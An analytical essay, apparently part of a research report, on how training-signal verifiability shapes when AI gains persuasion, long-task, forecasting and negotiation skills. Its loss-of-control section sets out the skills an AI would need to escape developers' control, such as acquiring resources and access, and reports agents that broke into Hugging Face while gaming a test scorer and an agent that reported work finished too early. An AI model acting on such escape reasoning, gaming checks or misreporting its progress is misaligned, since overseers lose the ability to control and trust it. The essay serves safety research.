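The AI models that beat the debaters were ordinary commercial ones that the researchers had instructed to argue from information but hadn't trained on opinion change, so these results don't show that a persuasion signal made them persuasive. Their skill probably came from wide knowledge, fast writing and general training, perhaps including approval training. Persuasion therefore advanced past expert level with little visible training on a persuasion signal, much as hacking skill may have advanced through ordinary programming. This counts against the idea that a skill's own signal determines when models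 acquire it.

### Attention, memory and action

Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk, unlike most people outside them. Velez and colleagues tested the difference by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified one and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

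Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an open argument. Their result combines two possible limits, that covert arguments are weak and that people seldom raise a given policy. Either would protect users, but the second would protect them less on subjects they discuss every day.

Early evidence from politics points the same way. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that in one campaign for the 2026 midterm elections, only 1.7% of the voters targeted by a text-message chatbot replied. Of those, 10–20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 people per 100,000 targeted. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans bought about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is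 much weaker evidence, because many other things affect elections and an advertisement isn't a conversation.

Tadepalli sees persuasion as a rare chance to test whether progress in evaluations carries over to messy real tasks, and thinks it hasn't so far. However, the reply rate is also a fast, automatic score. A campaign can send thousands of different opening messages and learn within a day which ones people answer. AI could therefore get better at winning attention through the same kind of training that makes it better at winning arguments, though attention is limited and rival campaigns would compete for it.

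Changes of opinion also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A developer who wanted lasting changes would have to wait months to give the reward, so persuasion would score 0 for delay on the verifiability scale.

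A change in people's stated attitudes is also a poor guide to their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked 14,779 British adults to support real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment.

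With so few data points, the first result is still compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5. The results by strategy are clearer. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it was the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. A model that could combine all the strategies gained 23.7. A reward based on opinion surveys would therefore favour the wrong method for a campaign that wanted action. The campaign could count signatures instead, which is just as fast.

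Training on approval, such as a thumbs-up, rewards a model for pleasing people, often by agreeing with them, whereas persuasion requires changing their minds. It might therefore produce a flatterer that rarely changes minds on purpose but leaves people surer of their existing views. Listeners are also poor judges of whether they have heard the truth. In the contest with the debaters, the share of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied, with a correlation of 0.05.

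### Manipulation and honest argument

Persuasion can be classed as a dangerous skill or a coordinating one, depending partly on how it is defined. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) uses "persuasion" for both, partly because people and AI systems told to change someone's opinion are likely to use both.

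In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief in the theory. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and more collaborative, so using those ratings as the reward would have trained the model to mislead.

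Arguments against the conspiracy, however, produced more of the large changes in belief than arguments for it, and had more influence on what people wrote in mock social media posts. A later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments. Telling the AI to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy. Such a rule weakens honest arguments much less. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that gave people relevant facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade them still lowered their belief in a conspiracy by 11.6 points on average, about as much as one told to persuade. An AI that had to argue without evidence did much worse.

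Persuasion has a fast training signal, and AI already exceeds expert performance at it. If persuasion counts as a dangerous skill, this supports the prediction that dangerous skills arrive first, although evidence from elections suggests that little harm has followed so far. If it counts as a coordinating skill, this weakens the prediction, because a coordinating skill would then be improving about as easily as the dangerous ones. Persuasion could help governments coordinate because they have to win public support for any agreement they reach, and correcting false beliefs about a rival could make an agreement easier to reach. Mediation could be a second coordinating skill that improves this easily, if mediators can learn from the approval of the parties.

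It is more useful to split persuasion by what the reward measures. Rewarding opinion change alone can train both honest and manipulative argument, because true and false claims moved people about equally in the contest with the debaters. Training honest argument also requires checking whether the claims are true. AI fact-checkers agree fairly well with professionals, so the check is affordable, but a developer has to choose to pay for it, and a campaign that wants only votes has no reason to. Without the check, the reward slightly favours manipulation. Adding it would remove most of that advantage, but a persuader could still mislead people by choosing which true statements to leave out.

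## Long autonomous tasks and the risk of losing control

Loss of control, in which AI systems act beyond their developers' ability to correct them, would probably depend on the ability to work unsupervised for long periods. Models have already become good at some very long tasks, even though this skill looks like one of the hardest to train. A model that works alone for days on a large program may get only a single pass or fail at the end, whereas a persuader can find out within a quarter of an hour whether a listener's opinion has changed. There must therefore be some way around the lack of frequent feedback.

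### One result after hours of work

Information theory puts a number on the problem. If a model passes a task with probability p, learning whether it passed gives on average

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. When passing and failing are equally likely, the result carries 1 bit, the maximum. When the model passes one time in a hundred, the result carries about 0.08 bit, because it is nearly always the failure that everyone expected. The formula treats success and failure alike, so a model that passes 99 times in 100 also gets only about 0.08 bit per attempt. That makes it slow to turn a fairly dependable model into a very dependable one.

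*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model gets from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. Ord estimated that for most of pretraining, each token (a word or a fragment of one) gives the model about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most 1 bit for a whole attempt, however long it is. An early reasoning model wrote more than 10,000 tokens on a hard competition problem. Ord guessed that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million on software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half.

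| Length of one attempt | Bits per million tokens if half of attempts pass | Bits per million tokens if 1 in 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | 81 |
| 10,000 tokens | 100 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 1 | 0.08 |

An attempt with 1,000 times as much text gives 1/1,000 as much information per token. Pretraining yields about 3 million bits from a million tokens, so on the longest tasks in the table, reinforcement learning gives a model millions of times less information per token.

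Long attempts are also slow and expensive, even when the final test is instant. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, a model has to rebuild an existing program without access to its code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. At $251 each, the 164,000 attempts Rad and colleagues used to train their small programming model would cost $41 million. At 14 hours a round, their 1,410 rounds would take more than two years, even if all the attempts in a round ran at once. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes a MirrorCode run that cost $2,600 and had no human involvement. If each round took 19 days, the same training would take 73 years.

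A METR researcher wrote in a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* that long tasks are hard to make for reasons beyond money. METR worked with Epoch AI on MirrorCode, and models seem to have mastered part of it before it was finished.

### Getting more than one bit

Ord called these figures ceilings. A model may not learn everything a signal offers, and some information is much more useful than the rest. For example, it nearly always helps with the task to know whether an attempt succeeded, but the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly matters.

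Developers can also raise the limit on how much they learn from each attempt by testing parts of a task. Suppose a job has 20 stages and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the whole job in 1.2% of its attempts (0.8²⁰), so a pass or fail at the end carries 0.09 bit on average. If a developer instead tests every stage, starting each one from a correct version of the stage before, each result carries 0.72 bit on average. The 20 results together carry about 14 bits, roughly 160 times as much, and the developer learns which stages went wrong.

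Partial credit does something similar without splitting the task, by rewarding an attempt for the share of tests it passes. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits of information, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Someone also has to decide what earns credit, and a model could collect points for finished components of a program whose overall design can never work.

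A blog post, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), offers a different answer, which its author calls speculative. Reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect results in a few hundred or a few thousand rounds. The post's explanation is that the few bits reinforcement learning provides all concern success at the task, whereas most of pretraining's bits concern details of wording that don't affect success. Some evidence for this is that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it gives the model a correction for every word.

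Reinforcement learning can only build on attempts that succeed, so developers first train the model on large amounts of text that resembles the task, until a reasonable share of its attempts succeed. The gains are narrow, which matches Ord's guess that reinforcement learning gives depth in the areas developers choose but little breadth. Ord's example is DeepMind's Go program, which was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses.

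Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* responds to Ord's related estimate of how much extra computing reinforcement learning needs. It points out that the data behind the estimate are thin and that training has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

### When the model can run the test itself

These remedies all concern training, but a model that can test its own work also benefits while doing the task. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks many forecasters, including him, underrated this. He explained why in April 2026 in Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering). He looked at software tasks that need no new ideas and can be checked easily with few resources. He had expected models' time horizon on these tasks to be about four times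 as long as on METR's suite. He now put it at about 20 times as long, and thought well over 100 times was plausible. For the public models of early March 2026, that meant tasks that would take a person between a month and several years.

The model writes a set of tests, works until something fails, repairs it, and continues for as long as the budget lasts. In the 20-stage job, suppose the model can test each stage and redo it up to twice. A stage then fails only when all three tries fail, which happens 0.8% of the time. The model finishes the whole job 85% of the time instead of 1.2%, with about a quarter more work and no further training. But if its tests miss half of the faulty stages, it finishes only 9% of the time.

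Greenblatt therefore sorts tasks into three levels:

1. tasks that a model can easily check for itself as it works
2. tasks that developers can readily check for training or evaluation, but that the model can't easily check itself
3. tasks that are harder for anyone to check

He thinks models lose far more ability when they can no longer check their own work than when developers can't easily check it. If he is right, the verifiability scale should also account for whether the model can run the check during the task.

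Self-checking works best when many small repairs add up to a solution, good tests aren't hard to write, and running them takes few resources. Greenblatt expects it to help less with software that runs many parts at the same time or depends on clever algorithms, because small repairs may never lead to a sound design.

In his own trials, he set a system built on commercial models to work on two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of labour. After he spent an hour or two writing guidance, it did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, but the code was poor and the system tended to report that it was finished too early. He also gave it an AI research task, improving something that experts had already optimised. It made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly by small adjustments, because it was bad at finding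 good ideas and choosing which to pursue.

One person's trials on undisclosed projects are limited evidence, but the MirrorCode results support the same conclusion. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does too, and it went beyond Greenblatt's claim in one respect because it needed new ideas, though a mathematician guided the approach.

The 20-fold figure also applies only to tasks that models complete half the time. Greenblatt expected the tasks they complete 90% of the time to be more like hours or days long. A model may also pass the tests without doing the job. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) observe in *SpecBench* that once coding agents write more than any developer can review, the tests become the only form of oversight. Their benchmark gives agents tests of each feature separately but withholds tests that use the features together, as a real user would. An agent that passes only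 the visible tests has written software that doesn't work for its user.

One critic replied to Greenblatt that such tasks are easy to split up rather than long. The critic proposed a different measure, in which an endless supply of people work on the project in turn, each handing over to the next after T hours. The horizon is the smallest T at which they could still finish the job. By this measure, the models' horizon might be a few days or a week instead of months or a year.

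Greenblatt accepted that this was reasonably likely but disputed how reassuring it was. He argued that models able to match a relay of people working a week each could speed up AI research a great deal, and that models may become especially good at leaving notes for one another. The critic agreed that the effects could be large, but in this scenario people would stay closely involved for longer, and there would probably be less reason to worry about AI systems' own aims early on. The risk of losing control therefore depends partly on who divides up the work, because a person who does so sees every part of it and would lose that view if a model did the dividing instead.

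### Faster progress at Anthropic

AI companies do a lot of checkable work, so if models are so good at it, the companies should be getting faster. METR had an unusual chance to look into this between August and October 2026, when its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

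Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes public evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, its models' scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

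METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, for example, then without AI Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers saw early signs of it doing so.

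Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also called off a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors), points out that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts. Readers have to take METR's judgement on trust, though METR took no payment from Anthropic.

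The result surprised even people who study the subject. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In April, Greenblatt had reasoned that models' skill at checkable work would help AI companies only moderately, because the companies would soon reach the parts of research that are expensive to check or require judgement. Either those parts slowed the companies less than he expected, or the benchmarks exaggerate the gain.

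The benchmarks contain mostly tasks with clear answers, and METR is uncertain how closely they track wider ability. Models are also close to the top score on many of them. Kinniment and colleagues reported similar measurement problems two weeks later. METR's assessment shows that checkable skills improved quickly and that this probably sped up AI research. It gives no rate of improvement for judgement or planning, so it can't show whether these skills fell behind.

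### The skills that loss of control would need

An AI system would need several skills at once to escape its developers' control and stay out of it. The table sorts these skills by how well they can be checked, using the verifiability scale and Greenblatt's three levels. The order in which they are expected to arrive is based on judgement.

| Skill | What shows success | Who can check, and when | Likely arrival |
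|---|---|---|---|
| Software work, including finding flaws | tests, crashes | the model, in seconds or minutes | largely here |
| AI research: engineering and small experiments | benchmark scores, comparison with code known to work | the model, in minutes or hours | arriving now |
| AI research: choosing directions, large training runs | whether the next model is better | developers, after weeks and at great cost | later |
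| Gathering money, computing power and access | a balance, a working login | the model, but against people and defences that react | access early, lasting income later |
| Sustained planning in an open setting | whether the plan worked | nobody until late | last |

AI research needs two rows because it includes different kinds of tasks. Greenblatt lists the parts that a model could check for itself, including writing a faster version of a known method and comparing the two on small cases, building internal tools to a clear specification, and testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. Most research at AI companies instead needs either expensive experiments or good judgment about which ideas are worth trying, and he thought AI models were years from matching top experts at that.

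A commenter on *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* expects AI to take over tasks that are expensive to check much sooner than tasks that are hard to check for other reasons. A large training run gives a clear result, and a rich company can pay for it. But it may never become clear whether a research programme was the right choice, because nobody runs the alternatives.

Although a bank balance is as clear as a test result, a model learning to gather resources can't keep starting from the same position, because customers, banks and security staff react to each attempt. Stealing access to computers is the exception, because developers can copy a network and let a model attack the copy as often as they like. This part of the skill should therefore develop alongside hacking in general.

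A model can work on a task for a long time without doing much planning. The model that worked for 19 days had a fixed goal and tests that showed what still needed doing. A system trying to stay out of its developers' control would have to choose its own next steps and deal with opponents, and it couldn't undo being caught. Self-checking helps much less in that situation. If none of the 20 stages in the earlier example allowed a second try, the chance of success would be back at 1.2%. That is only limited reassurance, because many copies of a model could each make an attempt. At 1.2% each, 58 independent attempts would have an even chance of at least one success.

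Greenblatt's impression is that models have poor judgement in many fields, and that their judgement improves substantially more slowly than their ability to carry out tasks. He thinks that outside the fields where developers train hardest, judgement comes mostly from pretraining, which advances perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. He also thought that pretraining might speed up in 2026. On this view, sustained planning should develop last, but it is unclear how far behind it would be.

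### Whether uneven arrival makes control easier or harder to keep

The gap helps in one respect, because a model that writes excellent code but plans badly will tend to make its mistakes where people can see them, and its developers still have to supply the direction. Developers could also study real misbehaviour by systems that aren't yet capable of a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes roughly this situation. It agrees with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

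However, automated AI research could close the gap before anyone uses it to prepare. Suppose that at the pace of 2024 and 2025, skilled planning would arrive four years after strong software skills. If those software skills doubled the pace of all AI progress, the wait would shrink to two years. METR's doubling applies only to well-specified tasks, so planning may not have sped up as much. A shorter wait would leave developers less time to prepare, and some of that preparation depends on the slow skills, since deciding whether an AI system is safe to trust with safety research takes judgement. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* argues for tracking partial progress on such hard-to-check tasks, because ability could build up unseen and then appear suddenly.

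Training on automatic checks can also lead a model to focus on the checker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents seemed to focus more on how the test's scorer worked than on stealing the answers. Cotra, a METR researcher, called the attack a major warning shot, and perhaps the last one, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

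Developers can test some defences quickly. They can check whether a sealed environment contains a model that tries to break out, or whether a monitor detects misbehaviour they planted, and they can repeat both tests thousands of times. Models that are good at checkable work should be able to help with these defences. It is much harder to check whether a model would behave the same way if it believed no one was testing it, because the test would have to make the model believe this.

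## Forecasting, negotiation and strategic advice: what signals there are

Several coordinating skills have a good training signal for a simplified version of the skill but a poor one for the version that governments need. For these skills, the argument that dangerous skills will develop first therefore rests on an assumption that is only half true, namely that nothing scores foresight, bargaining and judgement as well as a test program scores code. The table gives each skill a rough score from 0 to 3 on the verifiability scale.

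| Skill | What supplies the signal | Score | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting open questions | the event itself | 0 | answers often take more than a month |
| Forecasting past events | a dated archive of news | 1 | one outcome is weak evidence about a forecast |
| Bargaining with assigned payoffs | a program that adds up points | 2 | the cost of running the other side |
| Bargaining between real parties | nothing the parties agree on | 0 | private values, and talks that can't restart |
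| Mediation | the group's approval of a draft | 1 | people's time, and drafts that win approval by being vague |
| Monitoring digital records | violations that a tester planted | 3 | little, until a cheat tries something new |
| Strategic advice | the outcome, or an expert's opinion | 0 | the situation occurs once |

### How to score a forecast

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as the average of

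(o − p)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

The Brier score, where lower is better, works as a reward because honest probabilities score best on average. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who gives it 70% scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.21. A forecaster who gives it 90% scores 0.01 or 0.81, for an average of 0.25. On any single question like this, though, the overconfident forecaster has a 70% chance of getting the better score. The honest forecaster does better on average only because the overconfident one scores much worse when the event doesn't happen.

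It takes many questions for this advantage to show. Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, their average scores differ by d, and the gap between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of s. The difference stands out from chance at the usual 95% level once the number of questions reaches about

n = (1.96 × s / d)²

With s at 0.1 and d at 0.01, that is 384 questions. With that many questions, a real difference of 0.01 would pass the test only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 785 questions.

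Differences of this size matter in practice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the lead of superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) over the best AI model at 0.017, which was about a year of AI progress. Small contests can easily produce the wrong winner. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that a noticeably worse forecaster would win a 50-question tournament 24% of the time.

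Some forecasting questions never get a clear answer. The forecasting platform Metaculus had to annul 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 contest for AI systems.

### Training on the past without giving away the answers

Developers can avoid waiting for events by training a model to forecast on questions that have already been resolved. But it is hard to keep the outcomes from the model, which may have seen them in pretraining or may find them when it searches for evidence.

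Search engines can limit results to pages from before a given date, but later information often gets through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports an audit of Google's date filter on 393 settled questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained important information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. Old pages had been updated or linked to newer stories. A model's Brier score improved from 0.24 with clean pages to 0.10 with the leakiest ones. That false improvement is about eight times the gap between the best model and the superforecasters.

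The choice of questions can also leak information about the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that people who write questions about the past know what turned out to matter. If a developer draws questions from later news reports, a model can infer something about the outcome from the fact that a question was asked. Researchers can estimate the effect of leakage by comparing a model's errors on questions settled before its training data ended with its errors on later ones, after adjusting for difficulty. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes such a method.

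In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided most of these problems by using only events that came after the release of the model they trained, GLM-4.5-Air, and by restricting the model's searches to a dated news archive. This left them with 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, about a tenth as many as the programming problems Rad and colleagues used. To get more practice tasks from each event, they had the model forecast it on several dates, which produced 3,965 tasks, and scored every forecast against the eventual outcome. The model searched the archive, read articles and ran calculations before giving its probabilities.

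On new events from March to May 2026, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score adds up the errors on every possible answer, which makes the numbers larger, and spreading the probability evenly would score 0.771. The answer the model rated most likely came true for 50.5% of events, up from 41.6%. The trained model roughly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger commercial model, but the betting market was still well ahead, typically giving the true outcome about one and a half times as much probability as the trained model did.

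Training on forecasts from several dates per event, rather than one, improved the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, when foresight is most useful, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

Ye and colleagues also found that GRPO, the standard training method, distorts forecasts because it divides scores by the group's standard deviation. This does little harm when answers are simply right or wrong. But suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, and the model's guesses cluster closely around it. If the event happens, the outcome is four times as far from the guesses as it is otherwise, so their scores vary four times as much. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, so training gives cases where the event happens only a quarter of their proper weight. By Ye and colleagues' formula, this pushes the model toward about 6% instead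 of 20%.

In their experiments, models trained with and without the division picked the right outcome about equally often, but the division made the probabilities too extreme. A developer who measured only accuracy would miss this problem. The Brier score also has a weakness, because a correct low-confidence guess on a hard question barely changes it. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that adding a bonus for correct answers made the model guess more often and improved its accuracy, without worsening its Brier score on the validation questions.

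Developers can also train on events that haven't happened yet, which eliminates leakage. In *FutureWorld* (2026), a model forecast the answers to open questions and received its reward once they resolved. Its forecasts improved over eight consecutive days of training. This method works only for questions that resolve within days, and governments usually want forecasts further ahead than that.

### How AI forecasters compared with experts in 2026

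The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points a question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome, so the professionals' lead was equivalent to giving that outcome a probability about 22% higher in 2025 and about 0.3% higher in summer 2026. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual rankings.

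The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July. However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with AI systems answering different questions two years later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems were compared with human performance at a single point in time. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn.

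Another objection is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price along with each question it takes from prediction markets. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had done worse than repeating that price, and that none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters hadn't either. A good score on these questions may therefore require little more than repeating the market price. The Metaculus contest is better evidence on this point because it hides the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems.

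Most of this progress probably came from general improvements in AI rather than from forecasting rewards. Nearly all the leading systems in the spring contest were built by adding search and instructions to commercial OpenAI models. Metaculus also entered eight models in two versions each, and the version that reasoned for longer won all eight comparisons. Persuasion advanced in much the same way. Forecasting is a coordinating skill, and it reached expert level despite a slow, noisy signal, which counts against the prediction that such skills will lag.

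The forecasts that matter most for AI safety are a partial exception. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics that include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance do happen, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest a bias. Some experts Alexander spoke to disagree that there is a problem.

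### Bargaining for points

Researchers can make negotiation checkable by deciding in advance how much each outcome is worth to each side. In *From Overload to Convergence*, Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had people act as tenants negotiating a lease with an AI landlord. Each side had a private list of points for every possible term. If the rent included all utilities and cleaning, the tenant got 100 points and the landlord 35. If it included everything except electricity, the tenant got 55 and the landlord 65. The first deal has the higher total, 135 against 120, but neither side can tell this from its own list. The 32 participants did about equally well with one issue or three and worse with more, so there is room for AI to help people with complicated deals.

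A program can add up such points instantly, which makes them a good reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to buy products from a seller played by another copy of the same model. The reward for a deal was

(budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

If the buyer had a budget of $50 and the seller's cost was $30, a price of $35 earned the buyer a reward of 0.75. Walking away earned 0, and offering more than the budget earned −1. The program also blocked any price below the seller's cost, so the buyer couldn't benefit from a seller's mistake.

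The model first learned to open with very low offers. Between the 12th and 20th rounds of training, its offers were too low and sellers kept refusing, so it became more moderate and later learned to keep a seller talking. Its average reward rose from 0.01 to 0.77, while GPT-5.4, a generally much stronger model, scored 0.40 as the buyer.

When buying from GPT-5.4, a seller it had never met in training, the trained model kept about 41% of the available gain in each completed deal, compared with 18% when GPT-5.4 was the buyer. But the trained model closed only 75% of the possible deals, while GPT-5.4 closed 91%. If every possible deal was worth the same, replacing GPT-5.4 with the trained model raised the buyer's share of all the available value from about 17% to 31% and cut the seller's from 75% to 44%. The remaining quarter was lost because those deals never closed. This is a concern for anyone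 who wants AI to help rivals reach agreement, because the reward taught the model to get more from each deal but close fewer of them.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The most successful model opened aggressively and then made concessions, and it had both the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of deals. When the researchers trained their own models, imitating example negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but lowered the number of deals. Reinforcement learning then raised the number of deals but lowered the share, which the paper attributes to a reward that didn't differentiate between a sensible refusal and a foolish acceptance.

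The gains can also be small. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four models as sellers in contract negotiations over seven to ten issues. They tested each model in 1,152 negotiations with two buyers it hadn't trained against, and scored the results on a scale from −0.3 to 1. The smallest model, with 2.3 billion parameters, gained 0.001, and the largest, with 31 billion, gained 0.078. Tripling the size of the training steps helped the smaller models considerably.

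A further increase for the smallest model produced a gain of 0.050, but most of it came against the buyer from the same family of models as the training opponents. The seller had also begun to include fragments of computer code in 92% of its messages. It may have learned the habits of one family of models more than how to negotiate, and averaging over both buyers would have hidden this.

All these rewards count only one side's gains. The researchers know both sides' payoffs, so they could instead reward the total, or penalise a model for misleading its opponent, without making each check more work. At least in simulations, then, the signal for cooperative bargaining is as good as the signal for hard bargaining, but companies that sell negotiating agents have a stronger reason to train them to bargain hard.

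### When nobody can add up the points

Outside such experiments, nobody writes down what the terms are worth to each side. When an employer and a union settle on a 4% rise, the employer doesn't learn whether the union would have accepted 3%, and the union doesn't learn whether the employer would have paid 5%. Both have reasons to keep their limits secret, so the settlement doesn't show how well either side negotiated. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai's definition of an issue also excludes intangible concerns such as pride and saving face, which can decide whether a government signs an agreement.

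The number of agreements a model reaches is a poor training signal for negotiation. A theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite, which Bergemann and colleagues cite, implies that when neither side knows the other's limit, no set of rules can guarantee every worthwhile deal unless it lets someone lose by taking part or an outsider pays a subsidy. Even competent negotiators will therefore sometimes fail to reach a deal that was possible, and rewarding agreement alone would teach a model to give in.

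Success in negotiation is harder to judge when the effects take years to appear. A settlement that looks too generous may secure ten years of good relations, while a one-sided win may leave the other side determined to cheat. Negotiators who will meet again also care about their reputations, and a model can't learn this from a single simulated sale. A developer could simulate a long relationship, but would have to decide how much a grudge affects later deals, and the model would learn that assumption.

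### Mediation and the group's approval

A training signal is easier to get for mediation than for negotiation, because the participants can say whether they accept a draft. Researchers at Google DeepMind used this signal in 2024 to train a system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes an opinion, and the model drafts several joint statements. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks the one with the broadest predicted support. The members then criticise that draft, and the model revises it.

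In experiments with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators. Groups also ended up less divided, which didn't happen when members only exchanged opinions. The participants were members of the public discussing political questions, and they had no agreement to sign and nothing at stake. Later proposals would extend the method to groups of up to about 300 people, with an AI interviewing each member separately.

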